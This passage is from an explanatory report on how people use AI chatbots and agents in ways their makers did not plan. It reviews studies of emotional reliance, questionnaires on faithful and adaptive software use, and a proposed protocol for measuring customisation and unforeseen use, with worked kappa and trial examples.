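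These percentages are rough because automated systems did the sorting and a request can fit more than one category. A student who asks for help with an essay, for example, may also want reassurance. The percentages also count conversations or messages rather than people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, so readers can infer little from an average about the people most at risk.

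That paper and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) report a joint trial by OpenAI and MIT. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use at the start and end.

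People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it, and to see less of other people. This is the best controlled study of the question, but the researchers didn't control how much people used the chatbot, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps, but they couldn't adjust for later events, such as a friendship ending in the second week.

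After allowing for time spent with the chatbot, participants were on average slightly less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, and they socialised slightly less. The researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because every group used a chatbot. Without a group that didn't, the trial can't show whether talking to ChatGPT is better or worse for people than not talking to it.

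Studies of companion apps, which their makers do intend for emotional use, also have mixed results. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between the length of people's sessions and their loneliness. Problematic use was highest in two groups, one lonely and the other labelled "Fulfilled Dependent Users". A survey that measured only satisfaction with the app could miss the problem in the second group.

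OpenAI has since treated emotional support as something to design and test for. In August 2025 it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. In October it said it had updated ChatGPT's main model, with help from more than 170 mental health clinicians, to recognise distress better and avoid encouraging emotional reliance. It reported 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations, though these figures don't show whether users were better off. It also added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. This approach is close to the principle of preventing unhealthy dependency.

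Changing a product that people depend on can also hurt them, so a maker that discovers an unplanned use of this kind can't safely just block it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Laestadius and colleagues on users of Replika, a companion app. Some reported intense feelings of loss when the company's changes abruptly altered or ended their relationship with the chatbot.

### Good for the user, untested by the maker

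Someone who feels calmer after talking to a chatbot at three in the morning may have found a valuable use for it. If the maker never tested the chatbot on people in distress, the same conversation is also an uncontrolled risk. Dix was mainly concerned with what the user gains from a new use, and the Act with what the maker has checked. Both can be right about one conversation, so an evaluator needs to know more than whether the use was planned:

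| Unplanned use | What could go wrong | Who would bear the harm | How the maker might learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing tomatoes with a coding agent | A poor crop | The user | The user posts about it |
| Ranking applicants with a chatbot | Suitable people unfairly lose a chance of a job | The applicants | Perhaps never |
| Seeking emotional support | Dependence, or bad advice in a crisis | Mostly the user | Usage studies and complaints |

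The tomato grower risks little and can see whether the plants are healthy. The recruiter may rate the chatbot highly because it saves time, while rejected applicants cannot know that it ranked them badly. Users' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence about a new use when other people bear the harm. It is somewhat better evidence about emotional support, but people may not recognise their own dependence.

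Makers can correct a harmful use only if they find out about it. Schnurr points out that a maker may see little of how its customers use a system, especially if they build it into their own software. The Act doesn't appear to require a customer that changes a system's purpose to tell the original maker. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the duty to report serious incidents with Annex III systems will also begin in December 2027. The provider reports these to the authorities. In the hiring example, the provider would be the furniture company, which may not know it is one, and the chatbot's maker might not hear about the incident.

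Looking for unplanned uses also has drawbacks. Conversations about grief or loneliness are among the most private people have, so a maker that studies them has to protect users' privacy. A maker might also worry that recording a risky use would prevent it from later calling that use unforeseeable. But not looking would be a weak defence, because the legal test is what one could *reasonably* foresee.

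One of the 2026 amendments leaves even less room for such a defence. Since 2 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies even if a system's makers never intended such output, provided that it is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the makers lack adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, and makers must correct any misuse they observe or others report to them.

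## Questionnaires that measure faithful and adaptive use

The AI Act compares what people do with a system with the provider's stated purpose. Researchers in information systems, who study how organisations use computers, have made similar comparisons with questionnaires since the 1990s. They disagree on how to score departures from the developers' intentions, which lower a person's score on one scale and raise it on another.

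Salovaara (2011), in *Learning about Appropriation from Information Systems Research*, points out that the field grew out of management research, and that research in the field mostly aims to help companies introduce new systems smoothly. In this research, "appropriation" often means using a system as managers intended, which is nearly the opposite of what Dix meant.

### The spirit of a system

*Capturing the Complexity in Advanced Technology Use* (DeSanctis and Poole, 1994) presented *adaptive structuration theory*, which tries to explain why groups with the same software get different results. Much of the evidence came from group decision support systems (GDSS), programs that help committees and project teams collect ideas, weigh them and vote. *The Minnesota GDSS Research Project* (DeSanctis, Poole and colleagues, 2008) reviews twenty years of this work.

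The theory separates a system's features, such as voting or anonymous comments, from its *spirit*, the general values behind the design, such as democratic decision-making. Use is faithful when it is in keeping with the spirit. AURA Lab's *Adaptive Structuration Theory* gives the example of a system that lets a department submit and rank ideas anonymously. One team uses it faithfully, raising concerns frankly because comments are anonymous. Another goes against the spirit by using the ranking tool to approve whatever the manager already wanted.

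Each group also forms its own idea of the spirit, based on how somebody explained the system and what similar systems were like. If members think the system's purpose is speed, they may vote and rush to the next item. They are likely to do the same at the next meeting, so the group gradually develops its own version of the procedure.

Unfaithful use isn't necessarily bad. In the textbook chapter *Adaptive Structuration Theory*, Griffin describes a student who gets through more than a hundred slides in ten minutes, mainly to dazzle the class, and admits that PowerPoint's developers would probably be shocked. According to Griffin, Poole thinks such uses can encourage creativity without necessarily interfering with the task.

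### A scale for faithfulness

Researchers first judged faithfulness by closely analysing what group members said and did, which took a lot of work. Chin, Gopal and Salisbury (1997), in *Advancing the Theory of Adaptive Structuration*, offered a questionnaire with five items instead. They developed it with users of an electronic meeting system, first writing a set of items, then exploring how well these worked in two experiments and testing the final version in a third. In the third experiment, they checked statistically that the items measured the same thing, that it was distinct from related concepts, and that it was related to other measures as the theory predicted.

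One item asks whether the system's developers would disagree with how the group used it, and agreeing lowers the score. A high score means people believe they used the system as its developers intended. It doesn't show that they did, or that the meeting went well. Members of the team that approved the manager's choice might sincerely think the system was meant to record decisions, and so rate themselves as faithful.

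*Better Theory Through Measurement* describes a companion scale that measures how much the members of a group think they have agreed on how to use a technology. A group could score high on agreement whether or not the technology's designers would approve of how it is used. Agreement is also easier for people to judge than faithful use, because they don't have to guess what the designers wanted.

### Four ways of adapting a program

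*Understanding User Revisions When Using Information System Features* (Sun, 2012) measured *adaptive system use*, which means changing which features of a program one uses or how one uses them. The 253 participants were administrative staff in the United States who used Microsoft Office. Each described one occasion at work when they had changed their use of its features, then rated 17 statements about that occasion from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

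Sun developed the questionnaire by interviewing 14 Office users, asking judges to sort the statements into groups, and testing it on 106 students. Haake, Schacht and Maedche (2018), in *Adaptive System Use Revisited*, later repeated the study with 281 experienced users of Excel in the UK. The statements below are paraphrases:

| Behaviour | Example statement | Average, Office users | Average, Excel users |
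|---|---|---|---|
| Trying new features | I found out how some features worked by trial and error | 5.58 | 5.59 |
| Substituting features | I switched from features I had been using to new ones | 4.58 | 4.26 |
| Combining features | I put features together that I hadn't used together before | 4.57 | 4.37 |
| Repurposing features | I used features for jobs they weren't made for | 3.53 | 3.00 |

Repurposing had the lowest average in both studies. These figures don't measure how often people repurpose software in general, because each person chose one occasion to describe. The instructions also mentioned repurposing as an example, which may have encouraged people to report it.

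One of Sun's six statements about repurposing is that the developers would probably disagree with how the person used some features. This is almost the same as the item in the faithfulness scale, but here agreeing with it raises the score. Two other statements are about inventing new ways to use features and creating workarounds for the system's restrictions. A high score could therefore come from someone who enjoys experimenting or from someone who often has to work around the software's limits.

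The replication gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. Repurposing had a correlation of 0.49 with finding that features didn't work as expected, while trying new features had a correlation of only 0.09 with it. Repurposing and trying new features were almost unrelated (0.04), so adding all four behaviours into one total would mix quite different things.

### What leads people to adapt

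Sun tested three kinds of trigger:

- Novel situations include a new task, a change such as an upgrade, and seeing how somebody else uses a feature.
- Discrepancies are differences between what people expected a feature to do and what it did.
- Deliberate initiatives are requests or orders from other people to change.

Novel situations and discrepancies both predicted more adaptive use. The estimated effect of novel situations was 0.23 in Sun's study and 0.46 in the replication, where 0 would mean no effect. The estimates for discrepancies were 0.31 and 0.27. Deliberate initiatives had no direct effect in either study, but they were linked to more discrepancies, which predicted more adaptive use. One interpretation is that people told to use a feature adapt only once they notice that it doesn't do what they expected.

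The studies disagreed about what makes a situation novel. In Sun's study, new tasks mattered and other people's use didn't. Haake and colleagues found the opposite, and suggest that expert users get more from swapping methods with colleagues. Seeing a colleague's idea was also a common reason to customise at Project Athena. The earlier *Adaptive System Use* (Sun and Zhang, 2008) also supports the model, but its sample was 282 Office users, the same number who took part in Sun's survey before exclusions. The two papers may well share data, so the replication is a better check on the model.

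Both surveys asked people to recall the trigger and the response at the same time, so they can't establish that one caused the other. They also didn't measure whether the change helped. For example, the Athena staff who made their new window manager behave like the old one could truthfully have agreed that they had replaced some features and used similar ones in place of others, so they would have scored well on adaptive use even though they made those changes to keep working as before.

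### Who repurposes a digital camera

Salovaara, Helfenstein and colleagues, in *What Explains Differences in Users’ Inclination to Appropriate Technology for Unconventional Purposes?*, asked about purposes instead of features. Their web survey, which ran in Finland from November 2008 to January 2009, received 2,388 complete answers about eight unusual uses of a digital camera:

- as a mirror
- as a replacement for a paper map, by photographing one
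- for taking notes, for example when shopping for clothes
- as a scanner for documents
- as a memory stick
- as a lamp
- for giving step-by-step instructions in pictures
- as a periscope, for looking into places that are hard to see

For each use, people answered on a six-point scale. The lowest answer was that the use had never occurred to them, the next was that they knew it was possible but had never done it, and the highest was that it was one of their established uses. Each person then received two scores from 0 to 8, one for the uses they knew about and one for those they had tried. Separate scores are useful because, on average, 21% of answers were for uses people knew of but had never tried.

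Among people who knew of a use, 54% remembered at least partly how they had learned it. Of these, 39% had thought of it alone and 21% had learned it from others. Learning from others was less common here than at Athena, where everyone borrowed files, perhaps because people need help to write a complicated settings file but not to point a camera at a map.

To find out who repurposes cameras, the researchers analysed only people who called themselves snapshot takers, so that keen photographers wouldn't dominate the result. Understanding the technology and exchanging ideas with others were among the best predictors of both scores. Men also knew more of the uses overall, though they were no more likely to know that a camera could be used as a mirror or a lamp. An interest in exploring and learning did not significantly improve the predictions, which is surprising if people repurpose cameras mainly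 out of curiosity. Together, the predictors explained about a quarter of the differences between people.

These results are tentative. The researchers recruited partly through camera clubs and web forums. Salovaara also later reported that a social style of use was not linked to finding new uses in the way that technical understanding was.

The score also doesn't distinguish good uses from bad ones. Salovaara (2008), in *Inventing New Uses for Tools*, deliberately takes no position on whether a new use is harmful. Using a camera to look behind a radiator would count the same as using it to look over a neighbour's fence.

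A fixed list also goes out of date. Phones now come with a torch, a front-facing camera and document-scanning software, so at least three of the eight uses have become intended ones. Someone who repeated the survey today would find these uses very common, but could infer little from them about how inventive people were.

### Changes for oneself and changes for a group

Interviews can show why people changed a tool. For *Modifications and Innovations to Technology Artifacts*, Desouza, Awazu and Ramaprasad (2004) interviewed 20 software engineers at one company about Microsoft's programming tool Visual Studio. Most had moved into programming from business jobs within the past two years. They brought their laptops and showed the researchers what they had changed, which made their accounts more reliable than ones given from memory alone.

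Desouza and colleagues describe three kinds of change:

- *Personalisation* means changing the available options to suit oneself, for example by moving testing commands to where they are easier to reach.
- *Customisation* means changing the available options to suit a group, for example by reorganising folders to meet a shared standard.
- *Invention* means building an addition or using an existing function for a new purpose. One engineer wrote a program to move data between Excel and a project-planning tool, because the two didn't work together well.

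These terms are easy to confuse with their more usual meanings. In this scheme, personalisation and customisation are both deliberate changes by a user, and the system learns nothing by itself. They differ in whom the change is for. This distinction is useful because some of the engineers changed their settings only to follow rules their colleagues had agreed on, and a count of changed settings would not separate those changes from ones people wanted for themselves.

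The researchers also propose five stages, in which people learn to operate the tool, adjust it for themselves, adjust it for the group, invent new functions and finally become experts. The interviews support the early stages better than the last one, since none of the 20 engineers was an expert. Desouza and colleagues call their findings preliminary and acknowledge that people may skip stages or take them in a different order.

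### Applying the scales to a chatbot

The faithfulness scale assumes that users can recognise a system's spirit. DeSanctis and colleagues accept that the spirit is sometimes unclear, for instance because the designers changed during development or never thought it through. AURA Lab reports the criticism that a flexible platform with frequent updates may not have a single spirit.

A general chatbot is an extreme case. Most people would probably say no if a survey asked whether the developers would disagree with how they used it for a recipe, a poem or a tax question. Nearly everyone would then score as faithful, and any differences in scores would mainly reflect who thought they had broken the terms of service.

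Whether a use counts as faithful can also change without any change in what people do. OpenAI began designing ChatGPT for emotional support only after people were already using it that way, so someone who used it for emotional support throughout might have moved from unfaithful to faithful use.

It is also unclear whose intentions define faithful use. A recruiter who ranks job applicants with a chatbot may be following the employer's policy while breaking the chatbot maker's rules. The questionnaire would have to specify whether faithful use means following the employer's intentions or the chatbot maker's.

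Sun's scale has a different problem, because its statements are about features, but people do most things with a chatbot through one text box. For example, someone who has used a chatbot only to correct emails might start rehearsing difficult conversations with it. This is a new purpose for them, but they haven't tried, substituted or combined any features. They might not report repurposing a feature either, since a text box isn't meant for any particular task.

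Users may not know which features an agent used. Claude Code chooses its own tools, so a statement such as "I combined certain features" could describe the agent's behaviour rather than the user's. Discrepancies would also be a poor trigger to measure, because outputs vary so much that almost everyone will sometimes get something unexpected.

Researchers could replace "features" with "tasks" or "ways of asking", but they would need to test the scale again. Sun's evidence applies to Office, and even moving from Office to Excel changed which situations counted as novel.

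The camera survey would be easier to adapt, because its questions are about what people use the tool for. Separating "I know it can do this" from "I have done this" would be especially useful for chatbots, because many people assume they can do almost anything. However, a list of uses would cover only a small part of what people do with a chatbot and would soon be out of date.

Desouza and colleagues' distinction between changes for oneself and changes for a group needs the least adjustment. A survey of coding-agent users could ask whether they edited a personal or a shared instruction file, and whether they wanted the change themselves.

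## Building an evaluation from customisation and unforeseen use

Questionnaires such as Sun's depend on what people remember and how they describe it. Several recent proposals would judge AI tools by what people achieve with them. None of these proposals counts customisations or unforeseen uses, but an evaluation that did could borrow much of their design.

### Judging AI by what people achieve

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that AI products can do well on benchmarks and still fail the people who use them. One example is a model that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had performed strongly in internal tests, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases and wrongly raised alerts for 18% of patients.

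Their framework, SCU-GenEval (for "stakeholder-centered utility evaluation"), has three requirements:

- Measure what happens to users, not the qualities of the AI's output.
- Measure change over time, including how well people work without the AI after they have used it.
- Report results separately for different users, goals and settings.

They define the utility of a tool as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal:

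*U* = *C*<sub>after</sub> − *C*<sub>before</sub>

*C* is a set of measurements, such as the quality of someone's decisions or how much they remember later. The baseline can be what the person could do before they used the tool, or what they can do now without it. Suppose a programmer could fix five bugs out of ten in January, before using an AI tool. In June she fixes eight with the tool and four without it. The tool now helps her fix four more bugs than she can alone, but she fixes one fewer on her own than she did in January.

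Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate the third requirement with an imaginary coding assistant, DevAssist. It scores 89% on a benchmark, and engineers finish their tasks 32% faster with it. Its utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review, and a single average could hide the two negative scores.

The paper describes 28 real cases, all examples of the problem, so they can't show how common it is. Some are weaker than the sepsis case. The one on AI summaries and memory, for example, relies on general research about learning rather than on a product that failed. SCU-GenEval begins by listing users and their goals, so an unforeseen use would have no goal to measure it against.

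*Evaluations at Work* (Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues, 2025) assesses the model and the user together, because each affects what the other does. The researchers gave 34 people with finance or accounting experience up to ten hours to value an invented tyre company with ChatGPT's help. They had divided the job into 116 subtasks, and seven senior professionals graded the results.

Subtasks that came up in a person's ChatGPT conversation had 1.66 times the odds of a higher quality rating. Using more of ChatGPT's material was also linked to better work. But quality tended to be lower when ChatGPT introduced parts of the job far from what the person had already covered. Lepine and colleagues suggest that novelty may keep people engaged while making their work worse. This is a reason not to score a tool by how many new things people do with it.

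Participants chose what to discuss with ChatGPT, so they may have picked the subtasks it handled best. The transcripts also didn't include all of the work. In interviews, some participants said they had used a separate spreadsheet for the parts they didn't want to give to ChatGPT.

LinkedIn has to evaluate products whose uses nobody can list. *Measuring Success When GenAI Products Have Ambiguous Use Cases* (Newton, 2025) describes people using Microsoft's Copilot to write stories for an autistic child, find a use for leftover egg yolks and sort family photos. Because a team can't calculate a completion rate for tasks it never defined, Newton, who manages user-experience measurement at LinkedIn, would measure how successful the output was, how long it took and how many errors it had, and ask users whether it did what they intended.

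That question can be asked about any purpose, but some users can answer it better than others. The mother can see whether her child enjoys a story. But a recruiter who uses Copilot to understand the jobs he is filling, another of Newton's examples, may never find out which good candidates he overlooked. Newton would also ask whether people's lives would be worse without the tool, but someone with an unhealthy dependence on it might also say yes.

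Users can also help decide what counts as success. Demszky, Mah and Higgins (2026), in *Practitioner Voices Summit*, report on a two-day meeting where 61 mathematics educators from across the United States tried ChatGPT and discussed how to judge AI tools. Fifty-five of them produced lists of criteria, 211 in total. These are some of the themes:

| Theme | Teachers who included it, out of 55 |
|---|---|
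| Trustworthiness and transparency | 27 |
| Accuracy | 26 |
| Accessibility | 26 |
| Adaptability | 24 |
| Saving time and effort | 20 |
| Making students do the thinking | 20 |
| Teacher's control | 8 |
| Privacy | 1 |

Adaptability and control are the closest to customisation. Demszky and colleagues point out that adaptability can conflict with saving time, because a lesson plan that a teacher can refine repeatedly takes longer than one that is ready to use. A tool that wastes teachers' time could therefore produce a high count of customisations.

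The researchers think the figure for privacy was low because teachers assumed their school districts had already checked it, so it probably doesn't mean that teachers don't care about privacy. Participants also had only ten minutes to write a first draft, and most weren't sceptical about AI. The criteria are a reasonable starting point for teachers' tools, but evaluators would need to ask other users about other tools.

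### Five steps, starting before release

An evaluation of customisation and unforeseen use could combine these ideas in five steps:

1. Before release, write a list of intended uses.
2. Have two people sort the same sample of sessions into intended and unforeseen uses, and report how far they agree.
3. Count the customisations that are still in place after four weeks.
4. Count the unforeseen uses that recur and succeed.
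5. Give some users, chosen at random, a locked version that they can't customise.

This combination is untested, and its cut-offs are judgement calls. It would supplement ratings against guidelines, which can reveal faults before anyone has used the product.

Designers have to write the list before release because afterwards they can easily convince themselves that they expected whatever people did. Similarly, Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend registering an evaluation plan in advance because this makes it harder to replace a disappointing measure with a flattering one.

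Each entry should describe a user and a purpose, such as "a teacher writes a quiz on a textbook chapter". An entry like "help with teaching" would cover almost anything a teacher did. The list should also include every use in the product's advertising. Evaluators comparing two products should combine the makers' lists and use the combined list for both. Otherwise the product with the shorter list would seem to have more unforeseen uses.

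The same document should set out which uses the maker prohibits, how the evaluators will judge success, and whether people should be able to repurpose the product. If they shouldn't, as with a cash machine, the evaluators could stop there.

### Sorting sessions and measuring agreement

The two sorters should work separately so that they can't influence each other. A second opinion on each item also makes it possible to measure how far the sorters agree. The researchers couldn't do this in *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), because four trained people labelled 12,980 conversation records but only one person labelled each record.

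The usual measure of agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula:

*κ* = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

*P*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance.

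Suppose two people sort 200 sessions, with these invented results:

| | Second sorter: unforeseen | Second sorter: intended |
|---|---|---|
| First sorter: unforeseen | 45 | 15 |
| First sorter: intended | 15 | 125 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 sessions, so *P*<sub>o</sub> is 0.85. Each called 30% of the sessions unforeseen. By chance, they would both say "unforeseen" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of sessions and "intended" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so *P*<sub>e</sub> is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64.

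On a common scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, acknowledges that the scale's categories are arbitrary.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If each sorter called only 12% of sessions unforeseen and the two still agreed on 85% of all sessions, kappa would fall to about 0.29. Evaluators should therefore publish the table of counts with kappa, especially when they compare products with different rates of unforeseen use.

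Agreement between labellers can fall when they move on to new material. In *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025), four people labelled students' messages to a chatbot and reached an average kappa of 0.74 for broad categories. On new messages, which they labelled without further discussion, it was 0.58. An evaluation should report the second kind of figure, because it is closer to what another team could expect.

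Once people can sort the sessions reliably, a language model could sort the rest. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones and found kappas between 0.75 and 0.91. Sorting by intended use may be harder, because the model has to infer the person's purpose and compare it with the list. Categories like "content creation", which Anthropic used for Cowork, would be too broad.

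### Customisations that last

Evaluators should count a customisation only if it is still in place four weeks after the user made it, which excludes changes that people tried once and dropped. They also need to exclude people who have stopped using the tool, because an abandoned account keeps its settings.

Suppose 200 people start using an AI tool, and 80 of them save a standing instruction. Four weeks later, 50 of the 80 still have their instruction, but 15 of those 50 no longer open the tool. That leaves 35 of the original 200 people, or 17.5%, who have kept their instruction and still use the tool. Reporting only that 50 of the 80 (62.5%) kept their instructions would make customisation look much more successful.

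An instruction can also remain because its owner has forgotten about it. For a coding agent, evaluators could run a few of the owner's usual tasks with and without the instruction and see whether anything changes. Testing every instruction this way would be too expensive, so they would have to check a sample.

When people save a change, the tool could also ask why they made it. Four answers would cover most cases: to do something new, to fix an annoyance, to restore how the tool worked before an update, or to follow a team's rules. Without the reasons, a product that annoyed its users with every update could score well.

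### Unforeseen uses that recur and succeed

A use could count as recurring if the same person returns to it in at least three different weeks. This rule excludes most jokes and idle experiments, but it also excludes valuable jobs that people need only once, such as recovering wedding photos. Evaluators should therefore also count a use if at least ten people have tried it.

Success is harder to judge. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Two people judging whether the chatbot had completed the user's task agreed on only 62% of conversations (a kappa of 0.25). A language model's judgements didn't match either person's much better. This was partly because some conversations had no clear task, as when a user only wrote "Hi".

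Evaluators should therefore not rely on the conversation alone. They could ask users Newton's question at the end of a session and again a week later, when people have had time to find mistakes. They could also have an expert check a sample of the results. Some cases will remain unknown. For example, someone who asks an agent in May how to feed tomato plants won't know the result until summer. Evaluators should report such cases as unknown instead of guessing.

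### A version that nobody can customise

Comparing people who customise with people who don't would be misleading, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the most active Copilot users did more complex and more professional tasks than others. These users' conversations were already different early on, so they hadn't gradually learned to do this. Individual habits changed very little over the six months of the study.

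Random assignment deals with this problem. Half of the new users would get the normal version, and half would get one without saved instructions or adjustable settings. The model and everything else would be the same. Long and colleagues' study of a writing tool had no such comparison group.

A few details matter:

- Only new users should take part. Existing users would lose settings they relied on, and the trial would partly measure their annoyance.
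- People who share an instruction file should all get the same version.
- Both versions should keep accessibility settings, such as larger text, because some people can't use the tool without them.

The evaluators should compare everyone in the normal group with everyone in the locked group, including people who had the normal version and never customised it. Suppose each group has 400 people, and at the end 72% of the normal group and 69% of the locked group succeed at a test task. Among the people in the normal group who customised, 81% succeed. The best estimate of the effect of offering customisation is the 3-percentage-point difference between the two full groups, not the 12-point difference between the customisers and the locked group.

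Even those 3 points could be due to chance, because the margin of error with groups of this size is about 6 points. Detecting such a small effect reliably would take roughly 3,600 people in each group. A large company could easily run a trial that size, but few outside researchers could.

The trial should also include a task that people do without the tool, as Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend, and give separate results for beginners and experts. Customisation may help experts who know what to ask for but give beginners another way to make mistakes.

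A similar trial isn't practical for unforeseen use, because nobody can build a version that blocks only the uses they haven't thought of. Evaluators have to rely on counts instead.

### Two invented tools

Suppose evaluators sort 1,000 sessions from each of two AI tools. All of these figures are invented:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen sessions | 300 | 120 |
| Unforeseen sessions that recur and succeed | 60 | 90 |
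| Share of unforeseen sessions that recur and succeed | 20% | 75% |

Tool A scores higher than Tool B on the raw count, with 30% of its sessions unforeseen against 12%, but lower on the stricter count, with 6% of all sessions against 9%. People try many things with Tool A that don't work or that they don't repeat. This may be because it appears to do more than it can, or because it attracts people who like to experiment.

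The stricter count is better evidence that people have found lasting new uses. But it measures sessions, and a few enthusiasts could produce most of them. If three people accounted for 70 of Tool B's 90 sessions, its lead would be weak evidence that anyone else had found such uses. Evaluators should therefore also report the number of people.

The last row of the table would make a poor score by itself, because a tool with only two unforeseen sessions would get 100% if both were part of successful recurring uses.

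None of these figures covers the intended uses, which make up 700 of Tool A's sessions and 880 of Tool B's. If Tool B failed in half of those sessions, it could easily be the worse product, however inventive its users were.

### Workarounds that look like successes

A workaround can recur and succeed for months. The man who typed names into an empty document so that onCue would look them up was making up for a missing text box, but his use of the tool would have passed the tests of both recurrence and success.

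Suppose interviews show that 50 of Tool B's 90 successful sessions were workarounds for its faults, compared with 10 of Tool A's 60. Without these workarounds, Tool A leads by 50 to 40. The ranking from the stricter count can therefore also reverse, depending on why people used the tools as they did.

To find workarounds, evaluators can ask a sample of users what they tried first and whether they would switch if the tool offered a more direct way. They should then count workarounds separately and give the list to the designers. If people use the tool to work around a fault in another product, that is evidence in the tool's favour. For example, people who emailed themselves links were using email to make up for poor bookmarks.

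This remedy is only partial. People forget what they tried first, and some uses are both a workaround and a real discovery.

### Chatbots with no complete list of uses

The first step works best for a product with a limited purpose, since the maker of a general chatbot can't list every specific use.

Evaluators can instead look for patterns without starting from a list. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analysed 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They first sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 categories, then used software to group similar conversations without preset categories. The second method revealed uses that the fixed categories had hidden, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. They point out that a company's categories more readily capture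 the uses its designers anticipated.

This method finds uses that the categories missed, but it can't show whether the designers had foreseen them. OpenAI surely expected people to translate text, for example. For a general chatbot, evaluators could replace "unforeseen" with "new" and count the groups of conversations that appear in one quarter but not the previous one.

They would also have to follow the same people over time. Hicke and Tomlinson found that simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Bing Copilot's use in six months. Most of the overall change in behaviour came from new users who differed from earlier ones rather than from existing users changing their habits. A new use that appears in the totals may therefore come from a different kind of user.

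Counting new uses is a different measure, and nothing fully makes up for the missing list. The original measure makes more sense for a narrower product built on the same model, such as a tutoring app.

### Private conversations and harmful uses

To sort sessions, a person or a model has to read what people wrote. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid people to donate their own ChatGPT histories, and a program on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. Hicke and Tomlinson used Microsoft's records after software had removed personal details, and reported results only for groups of more than 200 users.

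Both methods protect people but hide some of what an evaluator is looking for. A new use often begins with a handful of people, so a minimum of 200 users would exclude it until it became common. Donation avoids that limit, but people with the most private uses may refuse to take part. The donors in the four countries were also people who did paid online tasks, and two thirds were men. An evaluator has to accept some loss of information, because the alternative is to read people's conversations without their agreement.

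Harmful uses can also recur and succeed, so a fraudster who uses a chatbot every week to write convincing messages would raise its score. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) treats unanticipated, contested and malicious uses as separate types of failure. Its example of unanticipated use is less obviously harmful than fraud. A college instructor uploads students' essays to a chatbot to check whether AI wrote them, and may be satisfied with the answer even if it leads to a false accusation against an honest student.

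Evaluators should assess every recurring use for harm before counting it as a success, and ask whom it affects besides the user. They should report harmful uses separately, because subtracting them from the total would imply that enough helpful uses, such as recipes, could make up for a harmful one, such as fraud. They could also interview people other than users, such as students or job applicants, although logs don't identify the people whom a use has harmed.

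### When makers aim for the score

Lepine and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The measures in this protocol would be easy to inflate:

- A maker could leave obvious uses off the list, so that they counted as unforeseen.
- It could prompt users to save instructions they didn't need.
- It could choose poor default settings, so that people had to change them.
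- It could hide a useful function and wait for people to discover it.

An outside organisation could prevent the first trick by writing the list itself from the product's advertising and manuals. Evaluators could partly deal with the second by recording which customisations followed a prompt and checking whether those customisations changed anything.

Poor defaults are harder to deal with because they would also distort the random trial. The worse the locked version, the more customisation appears to help. Evaluators could check whether the defaults were unusually bad by comparing the locked version with a competitor's product on its default settings.

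Registering the plan in advance wouldn't stop a maker from designing the product around the score. The best protection is to use these counts to learn about a product and to keep them out of rankings, advertising and staff bonuses. Researchers can do this in their own studies but can't make a company do it.
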